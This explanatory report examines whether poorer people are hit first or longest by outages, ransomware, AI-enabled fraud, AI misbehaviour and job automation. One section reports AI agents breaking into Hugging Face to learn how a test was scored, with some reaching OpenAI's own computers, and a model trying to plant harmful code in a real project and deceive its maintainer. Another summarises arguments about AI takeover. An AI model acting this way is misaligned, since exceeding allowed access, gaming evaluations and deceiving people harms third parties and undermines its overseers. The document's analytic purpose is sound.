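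Race mattered more than income. In the areas with the most minority residents, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. Grineski, Collins and colleagues surveyed 753 households five months after the storm for *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (2023). Income had no clear link with outage length, but after adjustment for income and other factors, Black households had gone without power for an average of 58.6 hours, compared with 34.8 for white households. Renters reported longer outages than owners (41.4 hours compared with 32.1), though that difference disappeared in some checks.

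Part of the racial gap could come from differences in wealth that income doesn't capture. In 2022 the median white family in the United States had about six times the wealth of the median Black family. None of these studies measured savings, so they can't show whether people with little saved were more likely to lose power.

Two households that lose power for equally long can also suffer very different harm. Texas attributed 210 deaths to the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning, and the true number may be above 700. Someone with a generator, or with a car and money for a hotel, had ways to stay warm that others lacked. In a non-representative online survey of 1,038 Texans, Flores and colleagues found that people without a degree were less likely to have had a working flashlight and three days' food and water.

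A longer outage can also cause more severe harm. Food in a full freezer stays safe for about 48 hours, according to Grineski and colleagues. The average white household got its power back within that time, but the average Black household did not.

### When criminals lock a hospital's computers

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. When hospital staff lose access to their computers, they go back to paper and may be unable to see scans or patients' histories. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched a database of attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurer that covers mainly older people.

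The study focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere, so patients who arrive afterwards may be healthier or sicker than usual. The researchers compared the death rate of those already in hospital with that of patients who had left the same hospital in the previous five weeks, then made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked. If the death rate rose more at the attacked hospitals, the attack was the likely reason.

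Neprash and colleagues found that hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and took up to three weeks to recover. Deaths among patients already admitted rose by 34% to 38%, or about 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 such patients. Nearby hospitals took in most of the people who went elsewhere, with no detectable increase in deaths among their own patients.

The death toll is less certain than the disruption. In an earlier draft of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay put the rise in deaths at 21% or 36%, depending on which hospitals they used for comparison, and the lower figure was only marginally significant. They also found no similar increase when they counted deaths up to 30 days after patients left hospital. Some patients who died during an attack may therefore have already been close to death.

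The attacked hospitals tended to be larger and less remote than others in the same states. According to Neprash and colleagues, they averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions a year, compared with 2,275 at the other hospitals. Only 6.8% were "critical access" hospitals, small and mostly rural ones that receive special Medicare payments, compared with 28.2% of the others. Attackers with better AI might choose different targets.

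Rural patients have fewer alternatives during a ransomware attack. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) reports that outpatient visits fell by 35.3% in the first week at rural hospitals and 22.0% at urban ones. Emergency visits fell by 10.0% at rural hospitals and 19.3% at urban ones. The smaller rural drop may only mean that patients had nowhere else to go, since the nearest hospital still working normally was four to seven times as far away. Losing several weeks' income is also more dangerous for a hospital that barely covers its costs.

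There is little evidence on poor patients, but the earlier draft reported results for Black patients. Among patients in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose by about 2.2 percentage points for Black patients, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 points for all patients. The difference might reflect which hospitals treated them, or how overstretched staff divided their attention. This result should count for less than the main finding because it covers one subgroup and comes from a draft.

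### Who ran out of money after the Change Healthcare attack?

In February 2024, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, a little-known part of the insurance group UnitedHealth that passed bills and payments between insurers, pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. When it disconnected its systems on 21 February, many of those payments stopped.

Patients at pharmacies were the first to notice, because many pharmacies could not check insurance or apply the discount cards that make expensive drugs affordable. Customers who could afford the full price could pay it and claim it back later, but others had to hope the pharmacist would give them the medicine on trust. Most pharmacies could process claims again by early March. Evidence about who went without medicine in those two weeks is mostly anecdotal.

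Doctors and hospitals ran short of money more slowly. They went on treating patients and paying staff, but insurers' payments stopped. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in the second week of March, 94% reported some financial damage. Large hospital groups could usually draw on reserves or borrow, but small practices often had only a few weeks' cash. UnitedHealth began offering loans on 1 March, on terms that the American Hospital Association called onerous, and Medicare offered advance payments from 9 March.

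The American Medical Association surveyed more than 1,400 respondents, mostly from small practices, between 26 March and 3 April. About 55% had used personal money to cover the practice's costs, and 31% had been unable to pay their staff. The survey was informal, and practices in trouble may have been more likely to answer. UnitedHealth estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, but it still made a profit of more than $14 billion that year.

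The doctors who used their own savings were not poor, and in that sense the attack didn't mainly hurt the economically marginal. But how long people and practices could last depended on how much money they had in reserve. Some patients couldn't pay for one prescription, and some practices couldn't cover a month's wages. A receptionist who wasn't paid in March may have had less to fall back on than the doctor who owned the practice.

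An earlier failure affected poor people first because it was in a payment system that only they used. On 12 October 2013, a test of backup systems at Xerox went wrong and stopped the cards that people in 17 American states used to spend their food benefits. For much of that Saturday they could not buy groceries with them, while ordinary bank cards still worked. The outage was over within a day, but benefits arrive only once a month, and a family that had planned to shop that day might have had no other money for food.

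### When large firms go down first

Failures of business software often hit large organizations first. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Home users and small shops mostly carried on as usual because they had never bought the software.

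The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That figure is a poor measure of hardship. Wealth also didn't guarantee a quick recovery. Delta, one of the world's richest airlines, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while some of its competitors were close to normal within a day or two.

People who never flew could be affected too. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, closed its local offices for the day. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at about a third of the 2,232 hospitals whose networks they could observe.

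The outages of November 2026 also started with large organisations. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

| Date | What failed | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | People around the world lost email and other workplace tools |
| 13 November | A Federal Aviation Administration network | Flights across the United States stopped for more than four hours |
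| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's internal systems | Customers and people sending them money faced delays |
| 17 November | Apple and Marriott services, and a National Security Agency (NSA) network | Users had trouble with apps and sign-ins, and the agency lost a classified network |

No evidence tied these outages to one another or to an attack, or showed that an AI system had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its failure. One outage did have an indirect connection to AI. The director of national intelligence said that the NSA's network had failed to restart properly after staff patched security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and AI had helped to find those flaws.

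People who earn and spend cash may be spared at first when these systems fail, but not all poor people are offline. In Kenya, market traders as well as bankers use the mobile-money service M-Pesa, so its failure would affect many poor people on the first day.

### Are the poor cut off first, or for longer?

These failures best support the claim that the economically marginal suffer longest. The hurricane and Chinese studies directly measure how long outages lasted, and Change Healthcare shows how quickly people without reserves run out of options. Texas is an exception on income.

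There is also reasonable support for the claim that the economically marginal would be hit hardest, but much of it is indirect. Researchers have measured the length of power outages far more often than their effects inside people's homes. The pattern of deaths in Puerto Rico fits the claim, and so does the distance rural patients must travel when their hospital fails. Deaths during ransomware attacks would be better evidence if researchers had compared rich and poor patients.

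Past failures offer little support for the claim that harm falls first on poor people. Criminals attacked larger hospitals more often than smaller ones, CrowdStrike's update crashed computers at big companies, and all income groups in Texas lost power at similar rates. The claim holds mainly for systems that only poor people use, such as benefit cards.

An AI-enabled attack or a misbehaving AI system might cause many failures at once, which could widen the differences. Crews would have more to repair, so the last people in the queue would wait longer. In the ransomware study, neighbouring hospitals took in patients because their own computers still worked. If every hospital in a region lost its computers on the same day, patients would need the money and transport to reach another region.

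## Whom would AI misuse or an uncontrolled AI system hit first?

Criminals can choose their victims, and most online criminals want money, so they choose partly by expected profit. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, explains that an attack is profitable only if its average gain exceeds its average cost over many attempts, including the failed ones. In the simplest case, the average gain is the chance of success multiplied by the payoff.

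If an attack has a 10% chance of success and costs $10,000 because a skilled person has to spend weeks on it, the criminal needs a victim with at least $100,000 to steal to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $168, a victim with $1,680 is enough. Far more people have $1,680 that a thief could reach than have $100,000.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts this with April, when a model first beat a small and weakly defended network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

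A real attack would probably cost more than $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to get around its cyberattack safeguards. The $168 also excludes the cost of finding a victim and turning stolen access into cash.

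The chance of success matters as much as the cost. This table gives the smallest payoff that would cover the cost of an attack:

| Cost of the attack | 1% chance of success | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| $168 | $16,800 | $1,680 | $336 |

If an attack costs $168, a badly protected business is worth attacking once it has $336 to steal, while a well-protected one is safe unless it has $16,800. Being poor offered some protection when attacks were expensive, but poor people with weak security lose most of it when attacks become cheap.

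### Why criminals have ignored most people

Criminals have usually had to choose between sending the same message to millions of people, at almost no cost per person, and putting hours of work into one victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that anyone who puts in the hours has to pick victims of well above average value and ignore nearly everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally open someone's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth.

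AI makes that kind of research cheap. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested language models on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as conventional software did. They also found an executive's affair that a blackmailer could have used. Searching all the emails cost about $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. At that price, an attacker could find it worthwhile to search the messages of people with very little money.

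Lower attack costs also make victims easier to find. When only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, a criminal wastes nearly all their effort on the wrong people. Herley considers a set of clues that is right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is a suitable victim. He calculates that the same clues are right less than 0.1% of the time when only one in 100,000 is. If lower costs make more people worth attacking, the clues become more reliable.

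Getting the stolen money out is harder to automate. Banks can reverse many fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices, often unwitting ones, who pass the money on before the bank notices. Each accomplice's account is useful only once or twice, so as long as accomplices are scarce, criminals have a reason to save them for the largest thefts. Scams in which victims send cryptocurrency themselves avoid much of this difficulty.

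When attacks cost less to carry out, poorer people become worth attacking, but richer people remain targets. A criminal with limited time would still start with the rich, while one who could run thousands of copies of an AI system might attack both groups at once. Lower costs are therefore a reason to expect the risk to spread towards poorer people, but not a reason to expect them to be hit first.

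### The Binance theft and the motives of states

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record had a very rich victim. Around 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance within minutes, according to Scripps News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). The theft shows how rich targets attract thieves more clearly than it shows what AI adds. The hackers took over one of Binance's own AI tools, but security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that none of the other steps needed AI.

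Binance could also cover its losses. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the company would absorb all of them and had already replaced 98% of the assets, as Altus (2026) reports in *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist*. Its customers may have had more to fear from follow-up scams. Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a banking trade body, expected fraudsters to contact them and offer to recover their money for a fee, according to Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Binance had not promised to reimburse anyone who paid such a fee.

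North Korea steals cryptocurrency to evade sanctions and, American agencies say, to help pay for weapons, so it has much the same reason as an ordinary criminal to prefer rich victims. States that want secrets or disruption do not need an attack to make a profit, and they choose their targets for political reasons. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the American government, mentions suspected Chinese state attackers who reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. A poor country with a powerful rival might well be attacked before a rich country without one.

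### Who loses money to AI-enabled fraud?

In 2025, the first year for which the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately, it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the trade news site PPC Land. That was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all online crime reported to the bureau. The true figure is probably higher because victims can't always tell that a voice or photograph was fake, as the FBI acknowledges in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion.

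People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million lost to online crime involving AI, or about 39%, according to Puresource News, a small news site. They make up about a quarter of the population. But they also bore about 37% of losses from all online crime, so there is little sign so far that AI has changed which age groups lose most.

Older victims of fraud are not necessarily poor. About $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which require victims with money to invest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, found that fraud losses reported by older adults rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. Most of the increase came from people who lost more than $100,000 (FTC 2025), and a person has to be fairly well off to lose that much.

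Older adults report losing money less often than younger ones do. Compliance Alliance, summarizing the FTC's findings, says this may be because older adults are better at avoiding a loss or more willing to report a scam that failed.

The FBI's figures do not show how rich the victims were. The best available substitute is a Pew Research Center survey of Americans about online scams of every kind. It found that 26% of people with lower incomes had ever lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% of those with upper incomes. The share also varied by age, from about a quarter of adults under 30 to 15% of those 65 and over.

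Poorer people therefore seem to lose money to scams more often, while much of the total lost comes from people with savings, as one would expect if criminals send scams that are cheap to run to everyone and save the expensive ones for the well-off. Pew's question did not distinguish AI scams from others or measure the size of losses, so it can't show whether AI is widening the gap. The official totals also miss many scams. In a poll reported in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), about three in ten American adults said they had been scammed out of money or personal information, far more than ever complain to the FBI.

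### Who can least afford to defend themselves?

Those who can afford strong security are still better protected against AI-enabled attacks. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

AISI's test network had several good defences, including automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The test is therefore less like an attack on a large bank than one on a small clinic or town council, which may have weaker defences and nobody on duty at night.

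Zorz points out that most organisations rely on cloud services, unlike AISI's network, which ran entirely on its own machines. A small charity that keeps its email with Microsoft or Google gets some of the protection those companies can afford. Organisations that run their own old equipment and have nobody to look after it are probably most at risk.

Ransomware attacks have tended to hit larger hospitals. If attacks become cheap enough, criminals may no longer have a reason to skip the small ones.

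Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do, but some defenders get access earlier than others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations" first and to paying customers over the following days. A few days' head start most helps organisations with engineers who can act on what the model finds. When a software company fixes a flaw, all its users benefit, but only after they install the update. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves people who update late worse off. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after AISI's test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The advice is sensible, but following it takes staff and money.

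Similar differences exist between countries. Many people who work on AI governance accept that some dangerous models will become widely available and want societies to adapt so that the models do less damage. Sceptics reply that most poor countries could not adapt by 2030. Defence against cyberattacks needs engineers, and defence against engineered diseases needs clinics, vaccination programmes and reliable supplies. Governments would also need to know whom to call at an AI company in an emergency. If an attack shut down the power grid, repairs could take much longer in a country with few electrical engineers. Attackers could also use AI to rob a new local digital bank so often that people go back to cash.

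This argument mostly supports the claims that poor countries would be hit hardest and suffer longest. Its proponent admits some doubts about it. The beliefs behind it are tentative, and "the developing world" includes both India, which could probably adapt in some ways, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the prospects look much worse. Some defences might also be easy to copy or buy, as airport security was after the September 2001 attacks. In some places, too few people may have the technical skills to misuse AI, though this would not stop an attack from abroad.

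Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, give a better reason to think that some poor countries would be hit first. They describe six dangers for the Global South (excluding China and Singapore): economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, cultural subordination, and AI that does not act on human values. The argument about war is the most direct. Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving governments in 2020, and more than 50 between other armed groups in 2017. If AI makes weapons more destructive, people who already live in war zones are likely to be harmed early.

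Abungu and colleagues also describe how quickly technology reached Myanmar, which was not ready for it. Fewer than 1% of people there used the internet in 2011, and about 44% did by 2020. The new users gained information and new ways to earn money, but social media also spread hate speech that made ethnic violence worse. This is a real precedent, but the claims about highly capable AI are still predictions. Plenty of poor countries are also at peace, and the danger in Myanmar came from ethnic conflict and weak institutions as much as from low incomes.

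### AI and biological weapons

The evidence that AI has made biological weapons easier for amateurs to produce is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but much better ones have appeared since.

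Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between help with known chemical or biological weapons and help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold for new ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

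The distinction matters for poor countries because rich ones already hold vaccines and drugs against some known diseases, such as smallpox.

### When AI systems acted on their own

Two incidents during security tests in July 2026 give some idea of whom AI systems might harm when nobody has told them to.

In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack the following month. It found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to OpenAI, a few agents also gained access to its own research computers.

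In the other, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In later replays of the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack when AISI told it that the target was a real and unrelated person.

Those affected were two technology companies and a software maintainer. None was an obvious target for a thief, and there is no sign that poverty played a part. They were affected because the AI systems could reach them and had something to gain by doing so. A company that stores AI models is more exposed in both respects than a street trader with a basic phone.

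Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and neither caused severe harm. Both also happened close to the people testing the AI, where one would expect a system under test to cause trouble. An AI system that runs a welfare office or allocates hospital beds could harm poor people from the start. Harmful code in a popular software project could also spread beyond its maintainer to thousands of organisations, and those without security staff would probably take longest to find it.

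### Would a takeover spare no one?

People who think that AI takeover has no special connection with poverty usually assume that it would ruin everyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines part of that assumption by asking whether humans would lose their power if AI systems gained a great deal of it.

Whether people would lose power if an AI system gained it depends on the kind of power. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they would not otherwise do, so an AI system that held it illegitimately would disempower them by definition. Power to do things is different, because one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, but the patients can also do more than before. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal,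 concerns this second kind, so it does not by itself show that people would lose anything.

Bales describes three ways they might. The last column of the table applies his account to who would be spared, a question he does not discuss.

| Form of disempowerment | What it means | Would it reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems illegitimately control what people do | Not necessarily, because AI systems might control only people whose work they need or whose interference they fear |
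| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to get food and shelter and build a good life | Only if AI systems took or ruined nearly everything that people need |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation | Yes, though everyday life might not change much |

Disenfranchisement alone could be fairly painless. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans have no say in what happens there, but they don't go hungry because of it.

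A takeover would ruin everyone's daily life only if AI systems had goals that no amount of resources could satisfy and the ability to take whatever they sought. Bales thinks such assumptions would make the case for disempowerment fairly strong, but he calls the existing arguments for them speculative. He wrote before the incidents of 2026, which make it harder to dismiss the idea that AI systems will seek unauthorized access. Even so, the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how a test was scored, which is a much narrower goal than acquiring unlimited resources.

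A takeover with more limited aims could affect some people very differently from others. Bales points out that AI systems might prefer trade to force, because people could fight back, perhaps using other AI systems. If AI systems paid for human work, the workers might even gain, but people with nothing useful to sell them would not benefit in this way. If AI systems did use force, countries with their own advanced AI and powerful weapons would be better able to resist or bargain, and few poor countries have either.

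The systems' capabilities would also matter. Bales describes a middle range of capability, the "Goldilocks zone," where AI systems could overpower people but would still need their work or have reason to guard against their interference. More capable systems might have no reason to control people, but could still endanger them by taking their land or energy.

The claim that a takeover would spare no one does not hold for takeovers in general. Bales's argument leaves it intact only for the most extreme kind of takeover and for extinction, which he sets aside.

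### What might run short before a takeover?

An AI system trying to gain power would probably need resources before it could take control. The effects would depend on which resources it took, though a very sudden takeover might leave no time for anyone to notice a shortage.

Computing power is an obvious target for an uncontrolled AI system, and most of it belongs to large companies in rich countries. Those companies and their customers would lose it first. Smaller customers might then suffer more, because a provider short of working machines would have good reason to prioritize its largest clients.

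In past blackouts and computer failures, poor people were seldom cut off first but often waited longer for repairs. Disruptions caused by AI would probably follow the same pattern, and a hostile AI system could lengthen the wait further by interfering with repairs.

Poor people are most likely to be hurt first when energy is scarce, because a shortage that raises prices makes people with little money cut back almost at once. Suppose an AI system took over so much generating capacity that the price of electricity rose by half. A household that earns $1,500 a month and spends $150 of it on electricity would have to pay another $75, or 5% of its income. A household that earns $9,000 and spends $270 would have to pay another $135, which is more money but only 1.5% of its income, so it could keep the heating on.

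The same can happen between countries. In 2022, European buyers replacing Russian gas outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for shipments of liquefied natural gas, and both countries had long power cuts. Hundreds of millions of people have no electricity supply, so higher electricity prices would not affect them directly. But many of them buy food grown with fertiliser made from gas, and fertiliser prices also rose sharply that year.

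## Who loses income when machines take over work?

Even when nothing goes wrong, AI can also make people poorer by doing their work for less than it costs to employ them. This has not yet happened to a large share of any country's workers, so the best evidence on who loses income, and for how long, comes from the effects of earlier machines and of a surge of imports that closed American factories.

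### When callers began to dial for themselves

In 1920, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the country's largest employer, went city by city, replacing most local operators in over half of the telephone network with mechanical switches. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

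*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to separate the effect of the machines from other changes in women's work. It covers more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to the machines by 1940. When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross also traced what happened to the women who lost these jobs. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the next census, ten years later. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

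Operators who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at all if their city had automated. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Automation had also moved women of all ages who still had jobs into occupations that typically paid about 5% less.

Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as young women elsewhere. Many became typists or secretaries, and some took lower-paid jobs in food service. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Employment recovered less in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

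AT&T hired almost only young, white, American-born women as telephone operators, so the operators were not the most marginal women in their cities. Larger and richer cities also tended to automate first. The women who lost most were those who had made a career of the job at a time when few employers offered women careers.

### Robots and Chinese imports

Industrial robots affected a different group. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and estimated how strongly robots had affected each between 1990 and 2007. They based the estimate on each market's initial mix of industries and on how fast those industries had installed robots in Europe. They used European figures because a slump in an American town could not have caused them.

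Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase over the study period, lowered the share of American adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The losses fell mainly on blue-collar workers without college degrees. The effects were small for the country as a whole but much larger in places that made cars, where companies had installed the most robots. The study compared places and did not follow individual workers, so it can't show which workers recovered.

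The surge of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s was a trade shock, but it also destroyed many factory jobs within a few years, and economists have followed its effects for longer. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson used a similar comparison of places and attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports.

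The growth in imports levelled off around 2010, but a 2021 follow-up by the three economists found that the places most exposed to Chinese competition still had lower employment rates and incomes per head in 2019.

*Places versus People* (2025), a follow-up study, found that employment in these places had recovered after 2010. But the new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, shops and restaurants, and went largely to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed. Few former factory workers moved into them. As with the telephone operators, the local economy adjusted mainly by employing a new generation.

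Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Jae Song, also followed individual workers from 1992 to 2007. Within the affected industries, people who started on low wages lost more of their earnings than those who started on high wages. A well-paid manager at a furniture factory could often find a job at similar pay in another industry, while a low-paid machine operator was more likely to move to another factory, which Chinese competition might then hit as well. This is the best evidence from past shocks that the same shock hurts its poorer victims more.

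Computers mainly threatened middle-wage workers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) summarizes research on recent digital automation, which made some middle-wage occupations obsolete and may have pushed some workers in them into less secure jobs. None of these shocks started with the poorest workers, though they left some displaced workers poorer.

### Why AI exposes better-paid jobs

Job exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually measure it with a government database that lists the tasks in each American occupation. In one common method, they ask whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this on its own, and half if it would need extra software.

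Suppose an insurance clerk has 20 tasks. A language model could halve the time for six of them by itself and for another eight with extra software. Each task that needs extra software counts as half a task, so the clerk's job exposure is (6 + 4) / 20, or 50%. The remaining six tasks, such as calming an angry customer, count as zero.

Exposure measured this way tends to be higher in better-paid jobs because more of their tasks consist of reading, writing and analysis. A language model can draft a contract, for example, but it can't clean an office. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence*, also finds higher exposure among better-paid American workers, although the pattern depends on how they use AI.

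A high exposure score can be good or bad for the worker. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for each client, the firm might take on more clients or employ fewer accountants. The scores predict fairly well who uses AI (their correlation with actual use is about 0.67). But they are based on what language models could do in 2023 and leave out robots, so they may miss part of the threat to physical work.

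The same pattern appears between countries. Roy's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* reports an estimate from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. Poorer countries have more farmers, builders and street traders, and fewer office workers.

The potential gains differ much less between rich and developing countries. AI could raise productivity in 18.7% of jobs in rich countries and 16.2% in developing ones, according to *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (Kitson, 2026). Many poorer countries would need reliable electricity and internet access before they could benefit. The lack of this infrastructure would also slow automation, which could protect people's jobs for a while.

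If the World Bank's shares are right, a worker in a high-income country is about three times as likely as a worker elsewhere to have a job at risk, but most of the workers with such jobs live in poorer countries. High-income countries have roughly 600 million workers and the rest of the world has about 3 billion, so the shares imply about 85 million jobs at risk in rich countries and 135 million in poorer ones.

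### Who can afford to lose a job?

Two people with equally exposed jobs may be in very different positions if they lose them. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure this difference for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the American workforce. Their index of "adaptive capacity", which is coping capacity for the particular case of losing a job, combines four things:

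- how much money workers could readily draw on, after subtracting debts such as credit card balances
- how well their skills suit other occupations, especially growing ones
- how many jobs there are where they live
- how many of them are 55 or older, since older workers find it harder to start again

Manning and Aguirre gave the four factors equal weight and scored each occupation from 0 to 100. A score of 75 means the average worker in that occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers.

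Exposed workers were better placed than average to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, work in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. In a version of the study that covers only 300 occupations, this group numbers 3.3 million, so its size depends a good deal on which jobs are included.

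Office and administrative workers make up most of the vulnerable group, as these examples suggest:

| Occupation | Job exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
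| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

A secretary and a marketing manager are almost equally exposed to AI, but the manager probably has more savings and more places to look for work. About 86% of the 6.1 million vulnerable US workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

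These workers are also more evenly spread across the country than the factory workers who competed with Chinese imports. In 90% of American urban areas, they make up between 3.1% and 5.2% of the workforce. The highest shares are in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, where governments and universities employ many clerks. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share is only 2.9%.

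The index gives only an average for each occupation, so a secretary with a paid-off house and substantial savings gets the same score as one who is behind on the rent. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the jobs people might move to will disappear. If AI took over many office jobs at once, a bookkeeper whose skills suited ten other office jobs might find that none of them was hiring.

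Many of the poorest workers, such as cleaners and farm labourers, are not among the 6.1 million, because language models can do few of their tasks. They would be poorly placed to cope if they lost their jobs, but current AI gives employers less reason to dismiss them.

Manning and Aguirre cite studies of earlier job losses in which displaced workers had unstable incomes for 15 to 20 years and a higher risk of death. Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. People with savings could search for longer and suffered less while searching, though there is little evidence that they found better-paid jobs.

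Low-paid workers do not always lose the largest share of their wages. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree took a 20% pay cut, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school. Another study found that more educated workers lost less. Even if the first study is right, a graduate whose salary falls from $80,000 to $64,000 is much further from hardship than someone whose wage falls from $25,000 to $24,250. Several months without any wage would be a greater danger to the lower-paid worker than the 3% cut.

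### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

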